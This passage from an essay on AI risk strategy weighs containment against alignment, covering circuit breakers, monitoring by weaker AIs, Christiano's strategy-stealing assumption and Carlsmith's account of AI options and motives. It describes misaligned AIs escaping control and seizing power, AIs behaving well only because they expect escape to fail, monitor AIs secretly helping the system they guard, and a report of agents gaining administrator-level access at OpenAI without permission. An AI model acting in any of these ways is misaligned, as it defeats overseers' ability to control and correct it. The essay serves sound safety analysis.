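Strong limits can also hide misalignment. If an AI behaves well only because it expects any escape to fail, its developer can't tell from its past behaviour whether it shares the intended goals. A simulation where escape looks easy might reveal whether it does, unless the AI realised it was being tested.

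People who trust one defence may neglect the other, which can cancel the benefit. Suppose better checks on cloud customers cut each misaligned system's chance of success from 1% to 0.5%. If developers then feel safer and test less, so that 200 such systems get out instead of 100, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 63%. Trust in alignment can likewise weaken the limits on accumulation. A hospital distributor that believes its purchasing agent is aligned may remove the spending limit that would have contained the agent if it was misaligned.

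Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such interactions out of their formula. They mention that traffic restrictions during a pandemic could slow research on a treatment, so one layer of defence might weaken another without anyone becoming careless. Similarly, a strict limit on compute could hold back the experiments that AI developers need to improve alignment training.

Developers and cloud companies could limit misplaced trust by each planning as if the other will fail. Developers would not count on cloud companies to contain a model when deciding whether to release it, and cloud companies would assume that any customer's agent could be misaligned. This would cost more than dividing the work, but a mistake by one group would be less likely to catch the other unprepared.

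### Limiting power instead of capability

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a loss of control in two steps. First, an AI's growing abilities give it more power, meaning the ability to change its surroundings. Then that power lets it escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's abilities to keep growing indefinitely. In their account, people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can block the first step, so they rely on alignment to make a powerful AI harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on preventing AI's growing abilities from giving it more power.

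Many of the proposed measures would apply at the accumulation stage. Besides restricting access, an organisation could design a system's actions so that people can undo them, and install *circuit breakers*, which stop the system automatically when some measurement passes a safe limit. Simpler and more reliable AI systems could monitor more capable ones.

This would be enough only if people working with AI tools remained about as capable as an AI working alone. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that chance limits how well anyone can do at many important tasks, and that trained people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

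The forecasting prediction has barely held so far. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reports on a Metaculus contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, using questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. If chance limits forecasting accuracy, AI should now level off near the human score. The prediction will soon be wrong if AI keeps improving at a similar rate.

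There is less evidence about persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly point out that many experiments ask people to do things that require little or no sacrifice, such as agreeing with a claim or giving a £20 bonus to charity. These experiments provide little evidence about whether an AI could persuade a guard to open a door.

Organisations would also have to choose to limit the power they give AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to encourage this, because poorly controlled systems make expensive mistakes, and they want regulation where market forces fall short. In their example of self-driving cars, the cautious company Waymo did better than more aggressive rivals. In November 2026, California barred even Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The cars kept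 running on city streets, and the state had reduced what the system was allowed to do without making it less capable.

This worked because people could see the mistake and Waymo has a business to lose. A misaligned AI on rented servers might have no licence or reputation to lose. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and they accept that one very large company could do catastrophic damage before its customers left. Competition may weaken human control most in these areas.

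A LessWrong reply, *AI is not normal technology*, agrees that organisations can be slow to adopt AI, especially where safety is critical, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact. Slow adoption limits the power people give to an AI, but does less to limit the power an AI takes for itself. Narayanan and Kapoor note that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, and the agents that gained administrator-level access at OpenAI did so without permission. Limiting AI's power therefore depends on computer security as well as on careful decisions about what to delegate.

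### Could well-behaved AIs hold back the others?

Defenders will also have AI, perhaps more than a misaligned system has, but *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that this may not protect them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) Attacking may be easier than defending, people may not trust the good AIs enough to use them fully, and the good AIs may lack the resources they need. Byrnes doubts that better computer security, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems.

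That leaves only extreme measures. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, let friendly AIs defend the world without accepting human correction, or build an enormous defence system after a first AI catastrophe. Byrnes thinks all of these are unlikely too, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AI so aggressively and a small mistake could be disastrous.

For this to be right, attackers' advantages have to outweigh defenders' greater resources. An attacker can ignore the law and needs only one way in, whereas defenders have to protect everything. But defenders control the machines they are protecting. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws far faster than people, and that free access to these tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders could examine their own systems more closely.

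Recent evidence from computer security supports parts of both arguments. Project Glasswing is an Anthropic effort to find software flaws with AI before attackers do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Finding flaws has therefore become much faster than repairing them, and Byrnes's argument depends on this kind of shortage. But according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it saw in autumn 2026. Those attackers were people using AI, and a more capable AI acting alone might not rely on such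 familiar methods.

Byrnes's conclusion also depends on how many dangerous systems there are. If there are ten, ordinary defences have to keep each one's chance of success at about 1% to hold the overall risk below 10%. If there are 10,000, they have to keep it at about 0.001%, which makes extreme measures look much more necessary.

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) describes a more hopeful possibility. The assumption is that whatever strategy a misaligned AI uses to gain lasting influence, a group of people with similar resources can "steal" (copy) it and gain about as much. Suppose people and their aligned AIs control 99% of the world's compute, and misaligned AIs control 1%. If the misaligned AIs invest in chip factories, the others can too, and the shares stay the same. If the assumption holds, defenders who start with most of the resources would not have to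 find every misaligned system.

The result is sensitive to small differences in growth. If the misaligned AIs' holding grew 5% a year relative to everyone else's, it would take about 94 years to catch up. At 50% a year, it would take about 11.

Christiano meant the assumption as a starting point for other arguments, not as a certainty. In the comments on his post, Wei Dai objects that an aligned AI may fall behind because it defers to its users even when they are mistaken. People might also fail to understand a misaligned AI's strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replies that a user could ask for something broad, such as making money and keeping the user in control of it. Dai responds that such instructions are much broader than those Christiano had used elsewhere to explain why his approach was safe. This is a real difficulty because narrow tasks are easier for a person to check,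 but an AI limited to them may lose to a rival that plans years ahead.

Christiano himself adds the exception that people might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote the six-premise case for AI catastrophe, raised another in a 2025 talk. Even if every AI were aligned with someone's values, people who cared about beauty or preventing suffering might lose out to those who pursued growth for its own sake, because resources spent on relieving suffering can't be used to build more factories.

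The assumption also concerns only shares of influence, so it offers no protection against an AI that can destroy what it cannot win. And it helps only if most of the world's capable AIs are aligned. Developers would have to prevent misalignment at creation in most cases before their AIs could keep the remaining misaligned ones from gaining influence.

### Options and motives

Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), combines the two defences in one account of how an AI decides whether to go rogue. It does so if its best way of going rogue looks better to it than its best way of behaving well. Developers can change the AI's motives so that it no longer wants to go rogue, or change its options by making escape harder or cooperation more rewarding. Carlsmith recommends doing both as fully as possible, so that each protects people if the other fails.

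Limiting an AI's options gets harder as AI improves, because blocking every route a company's staff can imagine may still leave one the AI can use. Carlsmith's main worry is that a very capable AI will find strategies that people couldn't anticipate or wouldn't recognise while the AI was carrying them out.

Carlsmith thinks that reliably containing a superintelligence will require better-than-human work, but not necessarily a second superintelligence. People and a group of weaker or more specialised AIs might be able to do it together. But untrustworthy AIs might secretly help the one they were guarding, and he calls relying on them "an extremely dicey game". Containing the most capable systems would therefore probably depend on having already created some trustworthy AIs.

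So he thinks limits on options are most promising for AIs that are not yet superintelligent. Developers could use those AIs to improve alignment research, then rely more on later models' good motives as the models become harder to contain. This plan requires a period in which AIs are good enough to do valuable research but too weak to defeat the controls on them. Developers would also have to use that period for alignment and not only to build more capable models.

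The period may already have begun. Claude has found ways to correct ten kinds of alignment failure in other models, and METR judged that Anthropic's July 2026 models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But it could be short. In May, METR expected that within months unauthorised deployments inside AI companies would become much harder to remove.

Suppose today's controls can hold each misaligned system's chance of success at 0.1% for two years, after which better AI raises it to 1%. If there are still 100 misaligned systems at that point, the chance that at least one succeeds will rise from just under 10% to 63%. If developers have used the two years to cut the number to ten, that chance will stay just under 10%.
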